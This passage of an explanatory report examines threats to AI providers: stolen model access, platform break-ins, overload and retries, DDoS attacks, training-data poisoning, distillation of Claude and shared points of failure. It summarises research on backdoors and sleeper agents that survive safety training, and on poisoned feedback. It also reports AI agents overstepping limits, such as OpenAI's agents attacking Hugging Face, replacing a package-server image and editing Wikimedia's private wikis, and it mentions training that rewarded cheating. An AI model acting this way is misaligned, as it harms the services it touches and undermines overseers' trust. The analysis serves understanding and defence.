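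The NCSC mentions open models and resellers together, so we can't tell from its statement how many attacks depend on stolen access. If most attackers run open-weight models on their own computers, closing down the resellers would have little effect on them. The agency also found that the agents were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. But the search for those weaknesses is now faster, and an agent can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

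### Why gateways are a shared weak point

An intruder who takes over a company's gateway can run up charges on every provider account whose key the gateway holds. A second provider would not protect the company, because the intruder would hold the keys to both.

Antipov reports that, according to Google, attackers exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, that gave them administrator rights. Antipov does not identify a victim or any losses, so the case is stronger evidence of the weakness than of the damage. Muncaster reports that Google expects criminals to look for more flaws of this type.

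There is firmer evidence of harm by the gateways themselves. In the measurement cited earlier, a few of them abused credentials or inserted malicious tool calls. A customer can therefore have a key stolen or an agent hijacked even if nobody has broken into the gateway.

Subscribers to illicit services face the same danger. A developer who buys a cheap subscription to stolen access and connects a coding agent to an LLM Mixer sends source code through a system run by criminals, and could become a victim too.

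### Break-ins at AI platforms in October 2026

Attackers have also directly targeted companies that supply AI developers. In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) of the cloud security company Wiz counted at least nine such companies that disclosed security incidents during October. They describe a series of attacks by AI agents that led to LLMjacking "at scale". Updates on 2 and 3 November added three more companies, bringing the total to twelve.

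The list includes several kinds of supplier. Fireworks AI, which disclosed an incident on 6 October, is itself a model provider that runs open-weight models and sells access to them. Lightning AI offers computing for building and running AI systems, Railway hosts developers' applications, and OpenCode makes a coding agent. A break-in at one such company can expose many customers' credentials, whereas a key left in public code usually belongs to one customer.

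The known consequences vary. The incident at Warp, which makes a coding tool, exposed logs of AI agents' work. At Brev, a service owned by the chipmaker Nvidia, unauthorised activity lasted from 4 to 20 October and may have exposed keys to customers' virtual computers, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had misused the keys. Brev and the other two late additions had not published technical details when Read and McCarthy listed them, so the count does not show that one group was responsible, or that every incident involved agents and ended in LLMjacking.

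Even so, the October cases go further than most of the thefts that Google described, because the criminals broke into the suppliers rather than robbing a provider's customers. Read and McCarthy's account also suggests that agents did much of the work. Attackers have therefore begun using their own agents in real intrusions, not just in laboratory tests. The intruders apparently still wanted access they could use or sell, which gave them a reason to leave the services running.

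## Could agents overload a provider?

There is no confirmed public case of hijacked agents overloading a major provider. Criminals who resell stolen model access need the provider to keep working, but a provider can run short of capacity even if nobody intends it. In 2026, growing demand strained Anthropic, OpenAI and the code-hosting site GitHub, and agents drove part of that growth. Attackers have also disrupted AI services, but in the best-known cases they used ordinary floods of network traffic, and agents had no known role.

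### Why some requests cost far more than others

A model processes the whole prompt and then produces its answer one token at a time, doing more computation for each token. Two prompts of the same length can therefore require very different amounts of work if one needs a one-word reply and the other needs pages of reasoning. The provider can't be sure how much work a prompt will take until the model has finished.

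Google's engineers met a milder version of this problem in ordinary web services. O'Reilly's *Handling Overload*, a chapter from Google's book on running reliable services, warns that requests per second are often a poor measure of capacity, because requests differ so much in the resources they need. Google prefers to count the processor time each request uses. In the chapter's example, a service has 10,000 processors, but the limits for four Google products add up to 13,000 processors' worth of work. The service's owner is betting that the products won't all reach their limits at once.

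A model provider that promises its customers more than it can serve at one time makes the same bet. Agents could make the bet riskier because many of them may start work at the same scheduled hour or react to the same event.

Agents also make many calls per task, and each call resends the history. Bai and colleagues found that people are poor at guessing which tasks will use the most tokens. Among problems that experts expected to take a developer less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. The models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 but about two million for Kimi-K2, a Chinese open-weight model. The researchers suggest that models cannot reliably detect when a task is hopeless and stop. An agent may therefore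 put the most load on its provider during tasks it cannot complete.

Total demand is easier to forecast than the cost of a single job. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), researchers reran coding tasks with identical descriptions and found that token use varied by a factor of about 1.34, far less than the thirtyfold extreme that Bai and colleagues recorded. Changing the description did not affect that spread, and the researchers could predict the distribution of costs cheaply. These regularities can help a provider with many customers plan for a normal day, but they are less useful when the number of agents suddenly jumps.

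### Who bears the cost of excessive use

Excessive use can hurt the customer, who pays for the tokens, or the provider, whose other customers may have to wait. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a review of web security for language models, describes both harms and calls the financial harm economic denial of service. Experiments published in 2026 provide much better evidence about customers' bills than about a large provider's capacity.

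Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, studied agents connected to an outside service that an attacker controls. They ran 243 sessions with models from six families and took token counts from the providers' usage records. The most expensive attacked session cost about $3.40 at list prices, while no normal session cost more than $0.025. Of the 69 attacked sessions the researchers could price, 51 went above $0.10, the limit at which they propose cutting a session off.

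In the most extreme session, the total input was 14,293 times the size of the first prompt. This ratio is also high for ordinary agents because they resend their history. It would reach about 217 in the hypothetical 31-round coding task described earlier, which involves no attacker. The provider can charge for all of these tokens, so the direct loss falls on the customer. The researchers did not measure whether anyone else's requests slowed down.

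They also built control software that runs on the customer's side and limits how much an agent can spend. It stopped all 41 recorded attacks they replayed. In a separate live test, it blocked all 10 attacked sessions and let all 20 normal tasks finish. Few developers have anything similar. The researchers found a relevant safeguard in only 17 of 95 randomly chosen public repositories of software that connects agents to tools, and just one of the 17 limited cost. A provider therefore can't assume that its customers' software will stop a runaway agent.

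The broader survey by Zhang and colleagues, a different research group, covers two kinds of excessive output. In one, the model stays on topic but continues for longer than is useful. In the other, it loses track of the task and may repeat itself indefinitely. Most of the evidence comes from a few open-weight models, which researchers can run and inspect. Commercial systems are harder to study from outside. The survey also found that researchers use different measures, which makes results hard to compare. Most of the countermeasures it reviewed aim to make normal use more efficient, and only a few are designed for deliberate attacks.

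There is even less evidence about the effect on other customers. Zhang, Xia and colleagues describe an earlier project, ThinkTrap, in which researchers got commercial services to produce long answers but measured the slowdown only on their own server. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) reports that longer answers mostly delay the person who requested them and barely slow other users on the same machines. A large bill for one customer is therefore poor evidence that a provider is close to failing.

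### Why a busy service slows sharply

A service can become slow well before it reaches its limit. The simplest model in queueing theory has one server that handles requests in order. The requests arrive at random times and need random amounts of work. If the server can handle *c* requests a second and *a* requests a second arrive, the mean time from a request's arrival to its completion is 1/(*c* − *a*) seconds. The table shows this time for a server that can handle 100 requests a second.

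| Requests arriving per second | Spare capacity per second | Mean time per request |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 0.05 seconds |
| 95 | 5 | 0.2 seconds |
| 99 | 1 | 1 second |

From the first row to the last, traffic grows by about 24%, but the mean time becomes 20 times as long. Random arrivals bunch together, and a server with little spare capacity is still working through one bunch when the next arrives.

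If 100 or more requests arrive each second, the formula no longer applies and the queue keeps growing. At 110 a second, about 6,000 requests would be waiting after ten minutes. If traffic then fell to 80, the server would need another five minutes to clear them, so customers would still notice delays after the surge ended.

Uneven requests lengthen the wait further, because short requests get stuck behind a few very long ones. The formula assumes that the standard deviation of the work per request equals the mean. If it were three times the mean, a standard extension of the formula gives a mean time of about 0.96 seconds at 95 arrivals a second, instead of 0.2, for the same total work. Something similar could happen where agents share machines with people who are chatting, since agents' prompts tend to be much longer.

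These figures illustrate a pattern and do not describe any company's service, because real providers use many chips in parallel, process requests in groups and turn some away. Providers can also separate different kinds of traffic. GitHub (2026) describes an incident on 8 June in which abusive automated traffic delayed requests until they timed out. For about two hours, roughly 17% of signed-out visitors' requests to the affected pages failed, with a peak of about 34%. The problem did not affect signed-in users, because GitHub used separate servers for signed-out visitors.

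### How retries prolong an outage

When a call to a service fails, the software that made it usually tries again. This is sensible for a brief fault, but it adds traffic when the service can least handle it. If a program makes up to three retries and a share *f* of all attempts fails, each request leads to 1 + *f* + *f*² + *f*³ attempts on average. That is 1.875 attempts per request if half of the attempts fail, and 4 if they all fail.

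The server in the previous example can handle 80 requests a second. But if a fault makes half of all attempts fail, retries turn those 80 requests into 150 attempts, which exceeds the server's capacity of 100. Rejecting requests also takes computing power, and Google's engineers warn that a server can become overloaded even when most of its work is rejecting requests. The overload may then continue after the original fault has ended.

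Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* warns that retries can turn a low error rate into a cascading failure, in which one overloaded part of a system causes others to fail. One remedy is a retry budget. In O'Reilly's chapter, a client program retries only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. This limits total traffic to about 1.1 times the normal level, or 88 attempts a second in the example. Google also limits each request to three attempts, but with that limit alone, traffic could still approach three times the normal level.

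*REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends waiting longer before each retry and randomly varying the delay so that thousands of programs don't all return at the same moment.

An honest agent can make an outage worse in a way these rules may miss. After its software stops retrying a failed call, the agent may start the whole task again, which looks like new work rather than a retry. A person who gets repeated errors may leave and come back tomorrow, but an agent working overnight can keep trying.

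Retries were involved in three ChatGPT incidents within nine days in February 2026. On 4 February, a cloud company took one of OpenAI's databases offline for routine maintenance, and the remaining databases had to take on its work. OpenAI (2026) reports that its internal services then kept retrying failed requests, which increased the traffic. The disruption lasted 53 minutes, and at its peak about 18% of requests failed.

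On 10 February, demand exceeded the capacity available for paid ChatGPT plans for about 105 minutes. The group of machines involved had not fully recovered its capacity after an earlier change. To restore service, OpenAI added machines, switched off some retries and rejected part of the traffic (load shedding). Two days later, according to OpenAI, a faulty software update caused many ChatGPT requests to fail, and retries again briefly increased traffic.

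OpenAI does not blame agents for any of these incidents, and the 4 February disruption did not affect the API that developers' agents use. But the incidents show that retries can worsen an outage at a large AI provider, and that those retries can come from programs inside the provider's own network.

### Attacks on ChatGPT and DeepSeek

In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, someone uses many computers to flood a service with traffic. ChatGPT and OpenAI's API suffered partial outages on 7 November 2023 and a major one the next day. OpenAI said the traffic looked like a DDoS attack, according to SecurityWeek's *Major ChatGPT Outage Caused by DDoS Attack*. A group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility, saying it targeted OpenAI because the company is American and allegedly cooperates with Israel.

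In 2024, US prosecutors charged two Sudanese brothers with running the group, as SecurityWeek later reported. Many security specialists had thought it was Russian. The prosecutors' long list of alleged targets included ChatGPT, Microsoft, airports and a hospital, according to CBS News' *2 Sudanese brothers charged with running cyberattack-for-hire gang*. The range of targets suggests that the group's methods did not depend on a weakness specific to AI services.

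On 27 January 2025, as its new R1 model was attracting huge numbers of users, DeepSeek said it was under "large-scale malicious attacks" and limited new registrations. TechTarget (2025) reports that NSFocus, a company that sells protection against such attacks, had detected three waves aimed at DeepSeek's API between 25 and 27 January, lasting 35 minutes on average, and two against its chat service, on 20 and 25 January. When DeepSeek moved its service to a different internet address on 28 January, the attackers targeted the new address.

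NSFocus identified the traffic as conventional network floods. These can block access to a service without running the model, so the heavy computation that inference requires gave these attackers no particular advantage.

NSFocus recorded an attack on DeepSeek on 20 January, the day of the launch. This timing also casts doubt on an example in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, which describes DeepSeek's disruption as overload without an attack. Heavy demand and the attacks may both have contributed, but the published evidence does not show how much of the disruption each caused.

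### Surges in legitimate demand

Paying customers can exhaust a provider's capacity as effectively as an attacker, but blocking them is an unattractive solution. Anthropic faced this problem in spring 2026. Its annualised revenue had grown from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by April. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that growth in consumer use had made its service less reliable, especially at peak hours. Fortune (2026) reported several recent outages and stricter usage limits at busy times, and said demand for agents across the industry was outgrowing the infrastructure to run them.

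Fixed-price subscriptions made the problem harder because an agent can work for hours without a break, far longer than a person on the same plan could keep typing questions. In April, Anthropic stopped subscribers from using their plans with outside agent tools such as OpenClaw. Boris Cherny of Anthropic said that "our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" (quoted in Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed*, 2026).

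Anthropic then obtained more computing power. On 6 May it doubled its coding agent's five-hour usage limits on several plans and removed peak-hour reductions for some subscribers, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?* reports. About a week later, it allowed outside agent tools again but charged their use to a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Unlike the earlier fixed price, the credit gives heavy users a reason to limit their agents.

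It is unclear from these accounts how much of the strain came from agents. In its statement, Anthropic emphasises growth in consumer use, which includes ordinary chat. Its decision to restrict agent tools is stronger evidence that these tools were a significant part of the problem, though the company may also have had commercial motives.

GitHub is more explicit about agents. It stores the code that many of them work on, so a single coding task can put load on GitHub as well as on the model provider. In October 2025, the company began work on a plan to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026, it had decided that it needed to design for 30 times its existing scale. Its chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, explained in April that the main reason was that agents' use of the site had accelerated since December. One proposed code change can involve storage, permissions, search, notifications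 and several databases, so a delay in any of them can spread.

GitHub took seven hours and 47 minutes to fully resolve an outage in August. The company said a new peak in traffic had saturated the systems that distribute requests among its servers, according to ITPro's *GitHub outage blamed on misconfigured policy as firm pledges resilience improvements*. A configuration error also contributed, so the outage can't be blamed on agents alone.

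### When a provider's defences make an outage worse

Some overloads happen without any unusual demand. On 14 July 2026, a change to OpenAI's traffic routing sent too many ChatGPT users to too few machines, and the web service failed for some of them for about 40 minutes, according to OpenAI. In another incident, an internal service repeatedly opened connections and used up capacity it shared with other systems. As a result, OpenAI wrongly rejected requests from its Codex agent with the error code it normally uses when a customer sends too many.

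A longer outage followed on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The two events had different causes. At 7:44 a.m. Pacific time, during routine network maintenance at one of OpenAI's infrastructure suppliers, the supplier's maintenance system extended the work to more equipment than intended and removed routes that carried traffic in and out of a region. Requests between OpenAI's services began to fail, which affected ChatGPT, the API and Codex.

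OpenAI's engineers started moving traffic away from the region at about 8:49, and the supplier had restored the network before 11:30. Then the supplier's automatic DDoS protection switched on in other regions and blocked traffic, causing a second round of failures. OpenAI had to ask the supplier to lift the protection from critical systems and raise its network limits. All the affected services had recovered by about 2:26 p.m., nearly seven hours after the outage began.

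OpenAI (2026) does not explain what triggered the protection. The traffic its engineers had moved, together with customers' software reconnecting, may have resembled a flood. The protection blocked legitimate customers while they were trying to return. Providers that serve agents need to react quickly enough to prevent an overload, but not so broadly that they cut off their own customers. This is difficult because thousands of legitimate programs reconnecting at once can look much like an attack.

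### The search for a case involving hijacked agents

In the closest known cases, nobody had hijacked the agents, or the target was not a model provider. For example, OpenAI's own test agents caused the 4 July outage of its package server, which affected an internal system. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and is not a model provider, said that OpenAI's agents had edited its private wikis and put a heavy load on its servers, according to TechSpot's *Wikipedia says rogue AI agents from OpenAI edited its private wikis*.

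GitHub has also reported a likely attack by a botnet, a network of computers that an attacker controls. Its search system became overloaded on 27 April and stopped returning results. GitHub did not identify the machines or suggest that they were running AI agents. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that the providers have identified no common cause for the outages on 3 September.

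An attack by hijacked agents could be hard to recognise because the agents would use their owners' accounts, and their traffic might look like ordinary heavy use. OpenAI's reports on its February incidents give the duration and technical cause but don't break down the traffic by customer or type of software, so outsiders can't use them to rule out a small contribution from hijacked agents. The overloads of AI services documented so far have simpler explanations, including conventional traffic floods, rapid growth and mistakes by providers or their suppliers.

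## Could agents corrupt or copy a provider's models?

A corrupted model stays corrupted until its provider notices and withdraws or retrains it, whereas an overload ends when traffic falls. Outsiders can't normally edit a commercial model, but they write much of its training material, and researchers have shown that a small amount of bad data can change a model. There is no confirmed public case of an attacker doing this to a major provider's commercial model. Copying a model by collecting its answers is much better documented.

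Providers usually train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web. In post-training, it learns to give useful and safe answers, using examples, people's ratings and automatically scored tasks. Outside material can enter the training process through public text, user feedback, saved conversations and files from model hubs.

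### Public text

Anyone can publish a web page, and a provider may later collect it for training. Planting material on such pages to change a model's behaviour is called data poisoning. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues examined ten popular datasets and found that outsiders could have altered part of their contents. The researchers did not alter the data themselves, and they warned the datasets' maintainers.

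It was long unclear whether an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents to corrupt a model. If it's a fixed share, the attacker needs 20 times as many bad documents for a model trained on 20 times as much text, which gives large models some protection.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a project by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Larger models received proportionally more text, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text, designed to make a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a particular phrase.

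The effect was unreliable with 100 documents, but 250 documents worked at all four model sizes, even though they made up only about 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. More clean text therefore did not protect the larger models.

The result may not apply to a commercial training run. The researchers put the documents straight into the training data, whereas an outsider would have to get them past a provider's selection and filtering. Leading commercial models are also much larger and go through extensive post-training. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the experiment does not show that the same number of documents could teach a subtler one, such as writing insecure code.

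Post-training may not fix a corrupted model either. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues gave models hidden harmful behaviours and found that standard safety training often failed to remove them. A provider's tests before release can also miss a behaviour triggered only by a particular phrase if no tester uses that phrase.

The closest real cases involve propaganda. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites about a third of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much lower rate, about 5%, in a test that year. They attributed the repeated claims mainly to topics on which chatbots could find few reliable sources. Many chatbots search the web while answering, so a repeated falsehood doesn't prove that anyone changed the underlying model.

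### Feedback and saved conversations

Some providers train their models on people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Findings differ on how easily an attacker could exploit these ratings. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) found that an attacker would need to control about 5% of the ratings to plant a hidden behaviour that survived training. At a large provider, that would be a lot of ratings for one person to control. But *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) showed in a laboratory set-up that a single user's ratings could teach a model false facts and insecure coding habits. The risk to a provider depends heavily on how it selects and weighs the ratings.

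User feedback has already made a widely used model worse without anyone attacking it. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and withdrew it within days. The company had added a training reward based on users' ratings, and said this had probably weakened other rewards that limited flattery. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but its scores looked good and OpenAI released it. The case shows that user ratings can affect a commercial model and that checks before release can fail.

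Saved conversations are another source of training data. OpenAI and Anthropic may train on consumers' chats, depending on each user's settings, but by default they exclude what businesses send through their APIs, so many companies' agents can't influence training this way. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot meant to learn from the public, was an early warning. Microsoft shut it down within a day of its launch in 2016, after what the company called a coordinated attack led Tay to post racist messages. Some of those messages only repeated what users had typed, so the case is weak evidence that users can make lasting changes to a model.

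More recently, Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) accuses Chinese companies of using customers' conversations to copy Claude, Anthropic's model. According to the report, Xiaomi saved its users' sessions, sent them through Claude and used the results as training data. Anthropic also found that SenseTime had trained on conversations bought from data vendors. A company that buys such transcripts may not know whether the seller changed them, though the report gives no example of tampering.

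### Files from model hubs

A file from a hub may contain hidden, harmful code that runs on the developer's computer, or it may be a model that someone has altered to behave badly.

In 2024, JFrog, which makes OpenAI's package server, reported finding about 100 models on Hugging Face that contained hidden malicious code. Such code is mainly a way to break into the computers of people who download the files. The evidence for altered models comes more from demonstrations than from real attacks. In 2023, the French security company Mithril Security changed an open-weight model so that it gave a false answer about the first person on the Moon, then uploaded it under a name resembling the original maker's. The altered model scored almost the same as the original on a standard test.

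Hubs scan uploads for malicious code, and newer file formats store a model's parameters without any code that could run. Developers can also compare a file's digital fingerprint with the one its maker published. A matching fingerprint shows that nobody has since replaced the file, as OpenAI's agents did with an image on the company's package server. It doesn't show that the original file was safe.

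### How companies copied Claude at scale

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Developers often use it legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic calls it illicit when a company secretly collects answers from another developer's models on a large scale without permission.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's outputs to copy its abilities, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Together they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that controlled large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated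 customers' requests.

A single request often looked harmless, so Anthropic detected the campaigns by finding tens of thousands of very similar requests from hundreds of accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts also had synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. Anthropic identified the companies from network addresses and other data attached to the requests. Some of this data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies in the industry had seen some of the same activity.

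Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The numbers in Anthropic's September report are much larger. It covers seven companies, and gives counts for five of them.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
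|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May–July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May–July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count given |

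The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total. Better detection may explain some of that increase. According to Anthropic, the counts also include requests that DeepSeek and Moonshot received from their own customers and secretly passed to Claude. The customers saw Claude's answers but thought they came from the model they had chosen.

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about one exchange every 100 seconds per account. A busy coding agent can make calls faster than that, so a cap on each account would not have revealed the campaign. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

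### Replies and later developments

None of the three companies accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of making 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. The September count covers some of the same period, so the two figures can't be added. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately comment on the September accusation.

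By then, the US government had taken up the issue. An analysis from Fudan University describes a White House memorandum of 23 April that called for companies and the government to share more information about distillation. In July, the White House accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. The US treasury secretary then raised the possibility of sanctions.

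Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation and credited original improvements to the model's design, according to the German broadcaster DW (2026). This denial leaves open whether Moonshot collected Claude's answers. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers criticised the lack of evidence for the US claims.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory supports Anthropic's general account and reports that the companies also targeted GPT, Gemini and Grok. However, it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have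 meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

China's commerce ministry called the advisory's allegations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. That defence doesn't address the alleged use of stolen credentials and false identities, which is the clearest difference between these campaigns and ordinary distillation. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot check its attributions without the underlying records.

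Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that by October, new defences had cut the amount of data that copiers obtained by around 90–99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that this figure measures reasoning tokens, which record how a model works through a problem and are especially useful for training. The copiers' traffic may not have fallen by the same amount.

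The US agencies also recommend that providers subtly alter the answers they send to suspected copiers, so that the answers are less useful for training. This would be a form of data poisoning. Honest customers could receive worse answers without knowing that the provider had mistaken them for copiers. According to the advisory, the Chinese companies already check the quality of answers for signs of such countermeasures.

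### What copying shows about coordinated attacks

Copying a model takes value from its provider without disabling the provider's service. Copiers need that service to keep working, as do criminals who resell stolen access. Claude works the same afterwards, but a competitor may have gained some of its abilities at a fraction of the development cost. How much competitors gain is disputed, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats it as the central question. Anthropic says its own research found significant improvements from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

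The campaigns show that organisations can run thousands of accounts together for months, replace the ones they lose and change targets within a day. An attacker who wanted to overload or manipulate a provider would need similar coordination. Most of the published evidence describes automated programs that followed a fixed procedure, and does not show that AI agents chose the steps. SenseTime came closer to using an agent by having Claude write its copying software and launch and monitor training runs.

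Copying has the strongest evidence of any way to interfere with a provider's models, although the accused companies' roles remain disputed. Malicious files have also been found on model hubs, but the known cases mostly threaten the people who download them. Poisoning a model through public text or feedback has worked in experiments. Feedback has also harmed a commercial model by accident, when it helped make an OpenAI model too flattering. Training that unintentionally rewarded cheating also harmed an OpenAI model.

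An attacker's agents might be able to plant lasting changes in a leading commercial model, but this remains conjecture. The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, because a hidden behaviour, unlike an outage, could go unnoticed until someone triggers it.

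## Do rival AI services share the same points of failure?

Rival AI services often depend on the same suppliers, so one fault can disrupt several of them. On 18 November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, which delivers pages for about 20% of websites, took ChatGPT offline and reportedly affected Claude too. The disruption lasted about five and a half hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). The outage also hit Downdetector, a site for checking whether other services are down (Axios, 2025).

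Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed on the morning of 3 September 2026. This was a correlated failure, in which services fail together more often than they would by chance, usually because they share a cause. There is good reason to suspect that two of the outages shared a cause, but none of the companies has confirmed this.

### How concentrated are the suppliers?

The clearest figures are for cloud computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold nearly 75% of the world market for rented computing infrastructure, the part of the cloud business most relevant to AI, according to *Big techs' AI empire* by Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. They explain that high fixed costs keep smaller companies out, and that the big three charge customers, including model providers, to move their data to another cloud. Those charges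 exceed both the cost of the transfer and the fees of smaller rivals.

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. Four companies with 25% each give 4 × 25² = 2,500. If one company had 70% and three had 10% each, the index would be 5,200, because squaring gives large companies more weight. A monopoly scores 10,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

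The three cloud companies' combined share of 75% puts the market at or above the US threshold, however they divide it. Their contribution to the index is lowest when they hold 25% each, which adds up to 1,875 before any other company is counted. Shares of 35%, 25% and 15% would contribute 2,075.

An AI provider's market share depends on what one counts. Outage reports can understate Anthropic's share because it sells heavily to businesses and developers, whose programs don't submit such reports. During the September outages, Downdetector received more than 35,000 reports about ChatGPT at the peak and about 1,400 about Claude, a ratio of 25 to 1. Shares by revenue, users or tokens could all differ, and they change quickly. Downloads of Grok fell from 20 million in January 2026 to 8.3 million in April, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*.

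Data centres for AI have become so large that a single site can matter to several companies. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an Epoch AI estimate that SpaceX's computing campus in Memphis, Tennessee, has 670,000 AI chips and 1.29 gigawatts of power capacity for them. SpaceX bought xAI, the developer of Grok, earlier in 2026. Its AI business, now called SpaceXAI, runs Grok on its own computers and rents capacity to competitors.

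Nvidia makes most of the chips used for AI, although Google and Amazon also design their own. If Nvidia stopped shipping chips, those already installed would keep working, but providers would grow more slowly. By contrast, a cloud or network failure can stop a service within minutes. The data centres and networks that rivals share therefore matter more for sudden outages than who makes their chips.

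This kind of sharing may not show up in the index. Suppose four model providers each have a quarter of the market, giving an index of 2,500. If two of them run entirely in one landlord's data centres and the others have their own, the shares by landlord are 50%, 25% and 25%, and the index is 3,750. Customers who look only at the model market see four independent choices when there are three.

### Three outages in one morning

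On 3 September, failures were reported at Claude and Grok within minutes of each other, and at ChatGPT more than an hour later. The times below are in Pacific time and come mainly from the companies' status pages and statements, as reported by WIRED and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

| Service | Problem began | Service restored | Company's explanation |
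|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 6:30 a.m. | 10:05 a.m. | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 a.m. | 8:17 a.m., though the incident stayed open until 9:55 | A "routing error" |

Claude's partial outage raised error rates for several models and affected the website, the API and Anthropic's coding and office agents. Grok failed on the web, in its apps, through its API and on the social network X. OpenAI's outage prevented some people from using ChatGPT and Codex.

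It is harder to say how long all three were down together. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) compares the status pages and puts the overlap at 93 minutes, from ChatGPT's failure to Claude's recovery. If OpenAI's fix at 8:17 ended the problem, the overlap was only 34 minutes. But *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that OpenAI's status page later recorded a second period of errors, so the true figure may be somewhere in between.

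Some customers had already arranged to use more than one provider, but this did not always help. Duke University's IT department logged failures of both OpenAI's and Anthropic's services that day (Duke OIT, *AI*, 2026). The makers of the coding tool Cursor said it was disrupted because Grok and Claude had failed, 9to5Google reported.

Google's Gemini was the exception. Users sent Downdetector about 500 reports of problems with it, but Google announced no outage, and CircleID found no matching event in Google's service history.

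### Was a cloud company responsible?

Early suspicion fell on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. 9to5Google noted that all three services use Azure and that user reports of Azure problems had risen. *Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Microsoft email recover after disruption* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that Microsoft's email service was also disrupted that day, which made the theory more appealing.

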